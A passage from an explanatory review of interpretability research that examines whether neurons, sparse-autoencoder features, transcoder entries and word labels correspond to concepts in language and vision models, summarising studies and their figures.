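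Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activations, and each sign counts as a separate pole. A neuron that responds to Colorado with positive values and to jazz with negative ones would have two poles with one job each, but most people would say that the neuron has two jobs. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole, and those two jobs may be different.

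The jump from 1.7% to 90% is less dramatic than it looks, because the models are different and the tools are better. The 2023 figure also came from automated explanations, while the new one comes from audits that also cover why responses belong together.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

Three weeks later, the companion paper supplied measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each word fragment to a few of many MLP blocks, the experts. Their main figures measure quite different things:

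| Figure | What the researchers did | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 92.2% and 2.9% | set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9% | how few activations matter for a given prediction |
| 95% | gave a language model a neuron's description and asked whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with random text for comparison | whether the description covers the right kind of text |
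| 73% | switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model guessed from the description | how much of the neuron's work the description captures |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word fragment. If the loss were 2, a 2.9% increase would raise it to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the right fragment by about 6%. That is a small drop for removing more than nine in ten activations. But the remaining neurons are different for every fragment, so the result doesn't mean that the others are useless. It also doesn't show that the remaining neurons have meanings.

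The 95% figure depends on the comparison with random text, which is probably an easy test. A description like "mentions of Colorado" will separate the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random ones even if the neuron also responds to Utah. Passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test.

The 73% figure is the most informative of the three because it connects the description to what the model does. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, of which at most 0.08 can be restored. Guessed activations would then recover 73% of 0.08, or about 0.058. The figure applies only to strong activations, a restriction Tigges and colleagues defend by showing that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%. They also had AI agents write texts from the descriptions, and these texts made neurons fire more strongly than anything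 in a collection of ten billion word fragments.

The paper counts a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons cause it to fire and which later neurons use its output, then grouping the cases where these connections are similar. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes, and the paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

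If almost any mixture of neurons in a network had a short description, these results wouldn't show that neurons are special. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines, which use mixtures of neurons as the units. Bau and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2017 by randomly rotating a layer's axes. The rotated axes carried the same information, but far fewer human concepts had a matching axis. The hundredfold difference that Arora and colleagues found in language models also suggests that neurons are special, since nothing in the model distinguishes the axes of a block's output from other directions. This comparison is rougher because an output has fewer entries than the block has neurons.

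### What a neuron adds

A neuron can also be easier to understand from its effects than from its inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

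This follows from the block's design, in which a neuron always adds the same vector *w*ᵢ, scaled by its activation and reversed when the activation is negative. It can't use one vector for software and another for the Bible. Whether the vector itself mixes unrelated concepts remains open. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

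They read the vectors with the J-lens, a linear map that researchers compute by averaging, over many positions in many texts, how small changes in a layer's activations affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt this average. The readings will therefore contain some errors, though there is no obvious reason noise would make mixed neurons look clean.

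The 1% figure is compatible with the old finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it concerns their outputs. The neuron for "John" has two kinds of input and one output, so a researcher would count two concepts by its inputs but only one by its output. By Barez and colleagues' definition, it might not represent a concept at all, because "John", like "bank", is a word with several meanings.

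### How clean, and for which models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and counted how many neurons the model still needed per word fragment. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with size in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

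For the model that Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai also found a less impressive figure. One expert in that model processes every word fragment, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Including its neurons raises the share of active neurons their procedure keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. With a more efficient ranking, the share would be 12%.

A list of 286,000 neurons is too long for anyone to read as an explanation of one complete prediction by a large model. But most explanations are about something narrower, such as why the model chose "are" over "is", and about 200 neurons were enough for that. The fixed budget may also exaggerate the rise, because larger models generally have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit.

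In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons receive only the fragments that the router sends there, so a neuron may look specialised partly because the router has already sorted its inputs. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same fragments with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't repeated this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on which fragment is being routed.

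The texts used to test a description also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the descriptions would work on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on ordinary text may fail in these situations, which are when someone overseeing a model most needs an explanation.

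Other researchers doubt that much has changed. According to *Media Monitor*'s account of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly conflict, since someone could describe every neuron well and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine. Cammarata agrees that it is an open question how much combinations matter.

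Some results still show far fewer readable neurons. *Darkness Visible* (2026) sorts the neurons of one MLP layer into 27 that are individually readable and about 3,040 that are entangled, so less than 1% are readable. The readable ones control how information moves through the layer, and the rest seem to hold knowledge spread over many neurons. Better tools might make more of them readable, but the result shows how much an estimate of readability can depend on the model, the layer and the standard used.

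### One concept or three

Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization, and counts the things a neuron detects as parts of one job if they are related in this way.

Other definitions in this field give different counts. Someone who labels examples would probably treat the letters, the abbreviation and the phrase as three concepts, because "Riyadh" contains "iy" but has nothing to do with home repairs. Someone who defines a concept as a direction must count one, because a neuron is a single axis whatever it responds to. The count would also be one for a neuron that responded to unrelated things such as Riyadh, jazz and lawnmowers, so it isn't very informative. If the three kinds of text form separate clusters in an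 earlier layer, Crabbé and van der Schaar would treat them as one region in three pieces, while Black and colleagues could count three units.

Tigges and colleagues' method counts a neuron's jobs by its connections. If the three kinds of text reach the neuron in similar ways and the same later neurons use the result, it has one job. If later neurons use its response to "iy" as information about spelling and its response to "do it yourself" as information about topic, it has at least two. How the neuron developed doesn't matter, since later layers receive only its current output. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups a neuron's responses by meaning and treats polysemantic neurons as widespread. The two methods could give different results for the same neuron without either result being mistaken.

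Tigges and colleagues say that whether a neuron counts as having one meaning can depend on what one takes to be a single concept. They cite Murphy and Medin, for whom explanations hold a concept together. Cammarata adds that the number of meanings changes with how many weak activations one includes. One neuron's strongest activations are for the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones are for other voyages and steam engines. If the weaker ones are included, the neuron has either one broader meaning or several meanings, depending on whether one sees a common theme.

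So the claim that "90% of neuron poles have one main job" depends on both the neurons and the standard for what belongs together. Cammarata thinks the exact number matters little compared with why things share a neuron. That is probably right for understanding a network in general, but the number matters when explaining a single output. For example, "The model mentioned tools because its do-it-yourself neuron fired" is a bad explanation if the neuron fired because the text contained "Riyadh".

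### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Even when a neuron has one clear meaning, the network may also represent that concept elsewhere. Suppose a model is choosing between "Denver" and an alternative with a score of 2.5. A neuron for Colorado adds 3 to the score for "Denver", one for the Rocky Mountains adds 2, and one for ski resorts adds 1. Switching off the Colorado neuron lowers the total from 6 to 3, which is still higher than 2.5. The neuron's description is correct, but the model can choose "Denver" without that neuron, and neither of the other two means "Colorado".

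Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They see this as encouraging because a fact can be spread across neurons and still be readable, but it is evidence against the idea that each concept has its own neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they also used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, perhaps because part of the information is outside those neurons. For steering, the vectors that neurons add worked about as well as trained methods.

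A concept may have no neuron of its own even when every neuron has a clear meaning. In the earlier layer where subtracting one neuron from the other isolated the stripes, someone could accurately label the first neuron "stripy or bright" and the second "bright", but neither neuron means "striped".

A researcher could test whether the Colorado neuron is the only one in its layer that carries information about Colorado by switching it off and training a probe for Colorado on the others. If the probe fails, the neuron may well be the only one. If the probe works, the researcher would have to change those other neurons too before concluding that the model no longer uses "Colorado".

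## Are dictionary features concepts?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If every entry in a learned dictionary had a single meaning, the dictionary would provide the list of concepts that the neurons don't. Many researchers interpret dictionaries this way, and the word "feature" makes it easy to do so without noticing.

### Three meanings of "feature"

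In papers on sparse autoencoders, a feature can be:

- a property of the input, such as the fact that the word "short" begins with S
- a direction in activation space, such as the one that a probe for words beginning with S finds
- an entry in a learned dictionary, which is a direction plus a rule for when it is active.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a dictionary entry a "latent" to distinguish it from a feature of the data. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) is less careful and describes dictionary size as the "number of learned concepts". This is harmless if "concept" just means a dictionary entry. But researchers choose the dictionary size before training, so if "concept" meant something in the network, they would be deciding how many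 concepts the network has.

An argument can slide from one meaning of "feature" to another. For example, someone might reason that a dictionary has a feature for words beginning with S, so the network has that feature too, and since the feature isn't active for "short", the network doesn't represent "short" as beginning with S. This argument moves from a claim about a dictionary entry to a conclusion about what the network represents. In a real case described below, the initial claim is true but the conclusion is false.

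### Recognisable and sometimes effective

One reason to treat dictionary features as concepts is that many of them are recognisable. Hindupur and colleagues list examples from earlier work that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew in language models, and to barbers and the shadows of dogs in vision models. Researchers did not specify these concepts in advance. Amplifying some features also changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of Claude in 2024, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The benchmark with 500 concepts showed that most dictionary features don't steer models this well.

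There is also a theoretical argument. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) assume that inputs come from hidden variables, only a few of which are active at once, and that a network has learned to classify these inputs as well as possible. They prove that if the network has enough neurons, the part of its activations that affects the classification is a linear mixture of the hidden variables. The variables can be recovered from this mixture if different sparse combinations of them never produce the same activations.

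Suppose a network represents stripes, grass and snow with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one is ever present at a time, we can always tell from the activations which one it is. But if two can occur together, activations of (1, 1) could come from stripes and grass with a strength of 1 each, or from snow alone with a strength of 1.41.

With too few neurons, the best possible network generally distorts the variables, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also assumes the directions are known, but a sparse autoencoder has to learn them, and several of the problems below arise in that learning.

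### The word "short"

As a dictionary grows, a general entry often splits into specific ones, such as "maths" into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the task of naming a word's first letter, where the right answer is always clear. In one dictionary for the language model Gemma 2, they found separate entries for words beginning with a small "l" and a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both entries are easy to recognise and someone may want either two entries or one.

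They found a worse problem in an entry for words beginning with S. It had an F1 of 0.81 but didn't respond to "short", which activated a separate entry for that word instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much in the probe's direction. Switching off the "short" entry reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other entry. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the entry's direction that matched the probe before switching it off. The model does represent "short" as beginning with S, but the dictionary includes this information in the entry for "short" rather than the entry for S.

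Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. As with the red triangle earlier, one combined entry for "short" and "begins with S" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Because many other words also begin with S, the dictionary keeps the general entry too, but that entry doesn't activate on "short". On artificial data with four properties, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one property occurred only together with another.

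Every sparse autoencoder tested showed absorption, and the larger and sparser ones showed more. The general entry therefore covers something like "words beginning with S, except 'short' and some others", which nobody would choose as a concept. These exceptions are also easy to miss, because researchers usually interpret an entry by reading the texts that activate it most. An entry for deception could look perfect in those texts and still miss every kind of deception that has its own entry.

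### Einstein in pieces

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries converge on the network's basic units once they are large enough. They used eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some entries added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In the dictionary with 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for "make sure". Others made the reconstruction worse unless they replaced similar entries, because they described information that the smaller dictionary already contained.

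To test whether the entries of a large dictionary could be broken into simpler parts, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. It broke the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the Einstein entry may well contain information that its parts leave out.

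"Einstein" can still be a concept even though it has parts, as "bachelor" does on the classical theory. The result is evidence against the narrower claim that dictionaries find a unique set of basic units. If a small dictionary lists "blue" and "square" and a large one lists "blue square", neither is obviously the set of units the network uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

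### Other seeds and random networks

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one so that their directions matched as well as possible, and counted an entry as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. For the small language model Pythia 160M, two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Among nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

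Many of the unshared entries are easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. One explanation is that the network has far more concepts than a dictionary has room for, so each run finds a different selection. Another is that there are many equally good ways to divide up the activations, none of which is the network's own. If dictionaries were sampling from a fixed set of concepts, we might expect larger ones to overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. This favours the second explanation without settling it, because the extra entries could all go to rare concepts from a very large set. Overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Those trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep only the *k* largest strengths.

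Random networks can also yield dictionary features that are easy to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where the same word received a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

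A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, which may be why a dictionary can find interpretable entries in it, such as one for "short", even though the network has learned nothing about words. Heap and colleagues found one measure that did distinguish trained networks from random ones, the number of different word fragments an entry responds to. This number rose in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. An entry for sycophantic phrases is therefore better evidence of learning than an entry for a single word, even if both have perfect descriptions.

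### Transcoders and neurons

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder imitates a whole MLP block. It takes the block's input, activates a few entries from a large dictionary and adds up their vectors to predict the block's output. Each entry, like a neuron, has a direction it responds to and a fixed vector it adds. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits because they consider the block's own neurons too hard to interpret.

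Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) that many transcoder entries are near-copies of single neurons. They compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that the transcoders imitate. They counted an entry as a near-copy if both of its parts had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding parts of the same neuron. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, near-copies made up 5.9% of entries but 57.9% of activations. In the late layers of the largest, they made up 37.1% of entries and 82.8% of activations. Near-copies were much rarer in early layers.

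The researchers also repeated the test with different seeds at one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Entries in dictionary | Found again with another seed | Near-copies of a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The largest dictionary has about 30 times as many entries as the smallest but only a little over twice as many that recur. Its 22,000 recurring entries are close to the block's number of units, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations of a neuron are counted separately. Most of the recurring entries in the smaller dictionaries are near-copies of neurons, but about half of those in the largest are not.

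Another test compared how the transcoder and the block respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The near-copies alone scored about the same, and all the other entries together scored only about 0.05. So researchers could have obtained most of the entries that best reflect the block's computation without training a transcoder.

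Some of the other entries are useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder entry responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. One layer of Gemma 3 4B used three neurons for the Russian word for "red", each of which also had other meanings. The transcoder combined neurons into cleaner entries for "red". It remains uncertain whether such a combination functions as a unit in the model. The study didn't examine sparse autoencoders for a model's running activation vector, so its figures don't apply to most of the dictionaries in the earlier experiments.

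### Can a dictionary list everything?

Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that sparse autoencoders could list everything a model represents, so that people could check, for instance, that it will never lie. For this to work, the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis must be true, and every direction must have a meaning that people can understand in isolation. Some researchers call this combination the strong feature hypothesis, and it could be false in several ways.

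A network can follow a rule that no direction represents. A chess program may choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of continuations, and the reason for the move need not appear anywhere in the program's activations. A direction can also represent something with no counterpart in the input, such as a counter for the steps of a calculation. Someone reading the texts that activate it would find no common theme and might discard it as noise. It is also unclear what a complete list of concepts would contain, because facts about dogs do not determine whether "dog" is one simple concept or a combination of breeds.

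These are possibilities rather than findings, and they mostly don't undermine claims about individual entries. A researcher can still show that a model has a direction for Hebrew, but the lack of a dictionary entry for deception wouldn't show that the model can't deceive.

A further objection applies even if every concept has a direction. Suppose a layer represents size as (1, 0) and furriness as (0, 1), and a bear, which is large and furry, as (0.8, 0.6). One later part of the network stores facts about bears, so it reads the activations along (0.8, 0.6) and gets 1. Another part deals with size, whether of animals or houses, so it reads along (1, 0) and gets 0.8. A third gets 0.6 for furriness. The network uses all three numbers. But if a dictionary contains all three directions and gives them these strengths, the reconstruction is

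1 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

which is twice the actual activation vector. The dictionary can include the right directions but can't give all of them the strengths that the network reads. With a sparsity penalty, it would use "bear" alone, for a penalty of 1 instead of 1.4, and give size a strength of 0 while part of the network is reading 0.8.

One could describe this network as having no concept of a bear, only a typical mixture of size and fur. With fifty attributes instead of two, that description would poorly explain how the network recalls what bears eat, because every stored fact about bears would depend on a mixture of fifty entries. The simplest description may differ from one part of the network to another. The example is invented, and how often real layers work this way is an open question, but "Einstein" and its parts could be a real case.

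### Better dictionaries

Some of these problems come from how researchers train dictionaries, and different training can reduce them. Bussmann and colleagues nest several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 entries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the smallest dictionary has an entry for words beginning with S but not one for "short", its reconstruction gets worse when the S entry doesn't activate on "short".

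With an average of 40 active entries, the nested dictionaries had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar ordinary dictionary. A first letter took up one entry on average instead of three. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variation explained instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. This is good evidence that absorption isn't inevitable. However, the researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which affects which concepts count as general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same entries across training runs or levels of sparsity.

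Other methods aim at stability directly. Paulo and Belrose mention one that trains two dictionaries from different seeds to agree with each other. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that instability may also arise because learned directions can lie far from any real activations, and they use a training penalty that pulls entries towards the data. Stability makes results easier to reproduce, but a stable dictionary can still be wrong. For example, principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but it can fail to identify the head in photographs of dogs.

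Hindupur and colleagues argue that no single design will work for every concept, because each sparse autoencoder assumes a particular geometry and finds only concepts that fit it. The ReLU version, for example, assumes flat boundaries. A version that always keeps the *k* largest strengths assumes that every concept needs the same number of entries. On artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, this version explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

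They also built a version called SpaDE, whose entries respond to activation vectors near a stored point. In a test with artificial two-dimensional clusters, the ReLU version reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 for one that a line couldn't. SpaDE reached 1 for both. The researchers designed the test around a weakness of the older versions, and they acknowledge that SpaDE also relies on an assumption, that distance separates concepts.

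This explains some failures of dictionaries, but it also means that researchers using them to discover concepts need to know how the network arranges its concepts before they can choose the right autoencoder. That arrangement is part of what the autoencoder was supposed to reveal. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a related distinction between dictionaries that treat concepts as directions and those that treat them as points. For the circle of weekdays, a dictionary of directions can use a group of entries that together span the circle's plane, and a dictionary of points can place entries around the circle. Someone who searches a dictionary of directions for a single entry that means "Monday" may find none, even though the group captures the circle.

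## Are words concepts?

Most people who use a neuron, a direction or a dictionary feature know it by its label, such as "Monday" or "envy". It is easy to take the label for the concept, but words and concepts come apart in three ways:

- One word can express several concepts, as "bank" does.
- Several words can express one concept, as "red" and the French "rouge" do.
- A concept may have no word. German has "übermorgen" for the day after tomorrow, where everyday English needs a phrase. One of the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero lacks even a phrase.

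Automatic naming can hide the last of these cases. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) learns dictionary features from the image side of CLIP and names each one after the closest of 20,000 common English words. The names often fit. For example, the feature named "asleep" picks out sleeping animals of different species. But because the method always uses the closest word, it also names features that no word describes. The invented words that Hewitt and colleagues propose would at least show that no existing word fits.

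### One neuron, three labels

Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) applied this method to a neuron in BERT's last layer, using three collections of sentences. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one collection would have given the neuron a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

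Other neurons did the same, averaging 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each collection occupying its own part of BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore often resemble one another, but they come from a different cluster in each collection.

Random directions produced the illusion about as often as neurons did. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. So a recognisable theme among a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents anything in particular.

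### Missed and false cases

A label also implies how a neuron will respond to texts that nobody looked at when choosing the label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons, all from the best-scoring 0.6%. Only 64% of the words generated to fit the labels activated the neurons, and the labels covered only 50% of the texts that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

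These labels had scored well because the original test rarely included the cases they got wrong. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. So the label will almost always get a perfect score, even though one of its two years doesn't activate the neuron.

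Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts to test whether the labelled neurons carried the concept. For most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their labels worked about as well as swapping random ones. Swapping neurons chosen by measuring their responses to the relevant words worked much better, so the layer had useful neurons that choosing by label missed. Newer descriptions, such as those by Tigges and colleagues, may do better.

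Better labelling wouldn't remove the vagueness of ordinary language. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained "related to". One was for pizza and "related food items", which could mean Italian dishes or pizza toppings. Counting the errors of such a label requires first deciding what it covers.

### What a unit responds to and what it does

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of a unit that needs two descriptions. Texts about bidding and competition activate it, but it makes the model more likely to output "war" in several languages. Together, these facts suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war". The label "bidding" would mislead someone who wanted to use the unit for steering.

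The researchers tested labels against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the unit and sentences that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first group activated it more. For outputs, the researchers amplified the unit and two random ones, and a language model had to pick which of the three resulting texts fitted the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

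For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, labels based on activating texts passed the input test 86% of the time and the output test only 37%. Labels based on the words that a neuron promotes passed the input test 71% of the time and the output test 46%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the two kinds of label for 100 dictionary features in Gemma 2. The labels were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the rest, one label was more general than the other or added something to it. The comparison included only labels that had already passed the tests, so it leaves out the worst ones.

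Even a label such as "positive sentiment" is ambiguous in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the label could mean that a feature predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, or that the model uses the feature to judge sentiment.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

Researchers now label millions of features and often score the labels as Heap and colleagues did, by having a language model judge whether marked words in a passage fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule that ignores the label can do better than the language models. In tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for dictionary features, passages that activated a feature averaged 1.9 marks, compared with 3.6 for passages that didn't. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating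 passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969 averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks. But a score of 0.838 can't show that a label is good if a rule that never reads the label scores higher. The labels do contain some information. In a version built to avoid such clues, the predictions of a scorer given the right labels had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, compared with 0.01 when the labels were shuffled. Chen didn't show that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong.

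A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed the largest public collection of labels written by experts and found that 82.1% of the features shared a label with another feature. If one feature responds to cities in Europe and another to cities in Asia, "names of cities" might score well for both. Scoring one feature at a time can't reveal this overlap, so the paper proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from others.

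Whole sentences can have a related problem. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a sentence, then tries to rebuild the vector from that sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction shows that the sentence was sufficient to recover the vector, but not that it correctly describes what the vector does in the model. The sentence could work as a code, much as "lack" worked as an instruction to Gemma to be brief.

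### Random words for images

With images, researchers often use the vector that CLIP gives a word as if it were the concept. To recognise a waffle, for example, they compare a photograph with the text "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape" and several similar descriptions, then average the results. This also seems to provide an explanation, namely that the object is a waffle because it is round.

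*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud". The table gives the average accuracy across eight image datasets.

| Text that accompanies the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 57.34% |
| descriptions written by GPT-3 | 58.56% |
| random words and characters | 58.57% |
| descriptions that belong to another class | 55.03% |

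Most of the gain seems to come from averaging over many versions of the text, regardless of their meaning. If meaning mattered, the description that best fits a photograph should be especially useful, but using only that one gave 54.7% on a set of eleven collections, slightly below the 55.0% for class names alone. The words still have some effect on CLIP, since the wrong descriptions made results worse.

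Adding a broad category to the class names helped more. For example, "land use" raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.8% to 48.9%. But such gains don't always come from the category's meaning, because accuracy on bird photographs was slightly higher with "land use" (52.6%) than with "bird" (52.2%).

*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) changed the test so that only one text for each class contains the class name. With this change, random strings don't improve accuracy. The researchers also used a few sample photographs per class to select descriptions that separate easily confused classes, which raised accuracy on birds from 51.8% to 53.8%. So the meaning of descriptions can help classification, but this doesn't show that CLIP detects the property described. For example, "sailing through the air" may separate albatrosses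 from penguins because the albatross photographs show sky.

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that CLIP often scores a concept's name higher for images without the concept than for images with it, with failure rates of 40–50%.

Concept bottleneck models built on these word vectors can be accurate even when the words have nothing to do with the images. Suppose a layer has activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the bottleneck has two units named after random strings, with outputs *c*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *c*₂ = *a*₁ − *a*₂. The next layer can recover *a*₁ as (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2 and *a*₂ as (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2, so the bottleneck has removed no information. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear models of this kind exceed 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images with either random strings or terms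 from Roman law as their concepts. With a nonlinear step added, models using random strings were about 25 percentage points less accurate than models using relevant concepts, which would still put them at about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

How researchers label the training images also matters. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), one method marked each concept as present only in images of the classes assigned to it. Learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the class, so random words almost matched the original network's accuracy in classifying bird species with only one or two concepts per decision. When De Santis and colleagues removed the link to classes, real concepts did better than random words if each decision relied on only a few of them, but this advantage largely disappeared with ten or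 more. A bottleneck model's accuracy is therefore evidence for its concepts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy with random words.

### Probes that read words

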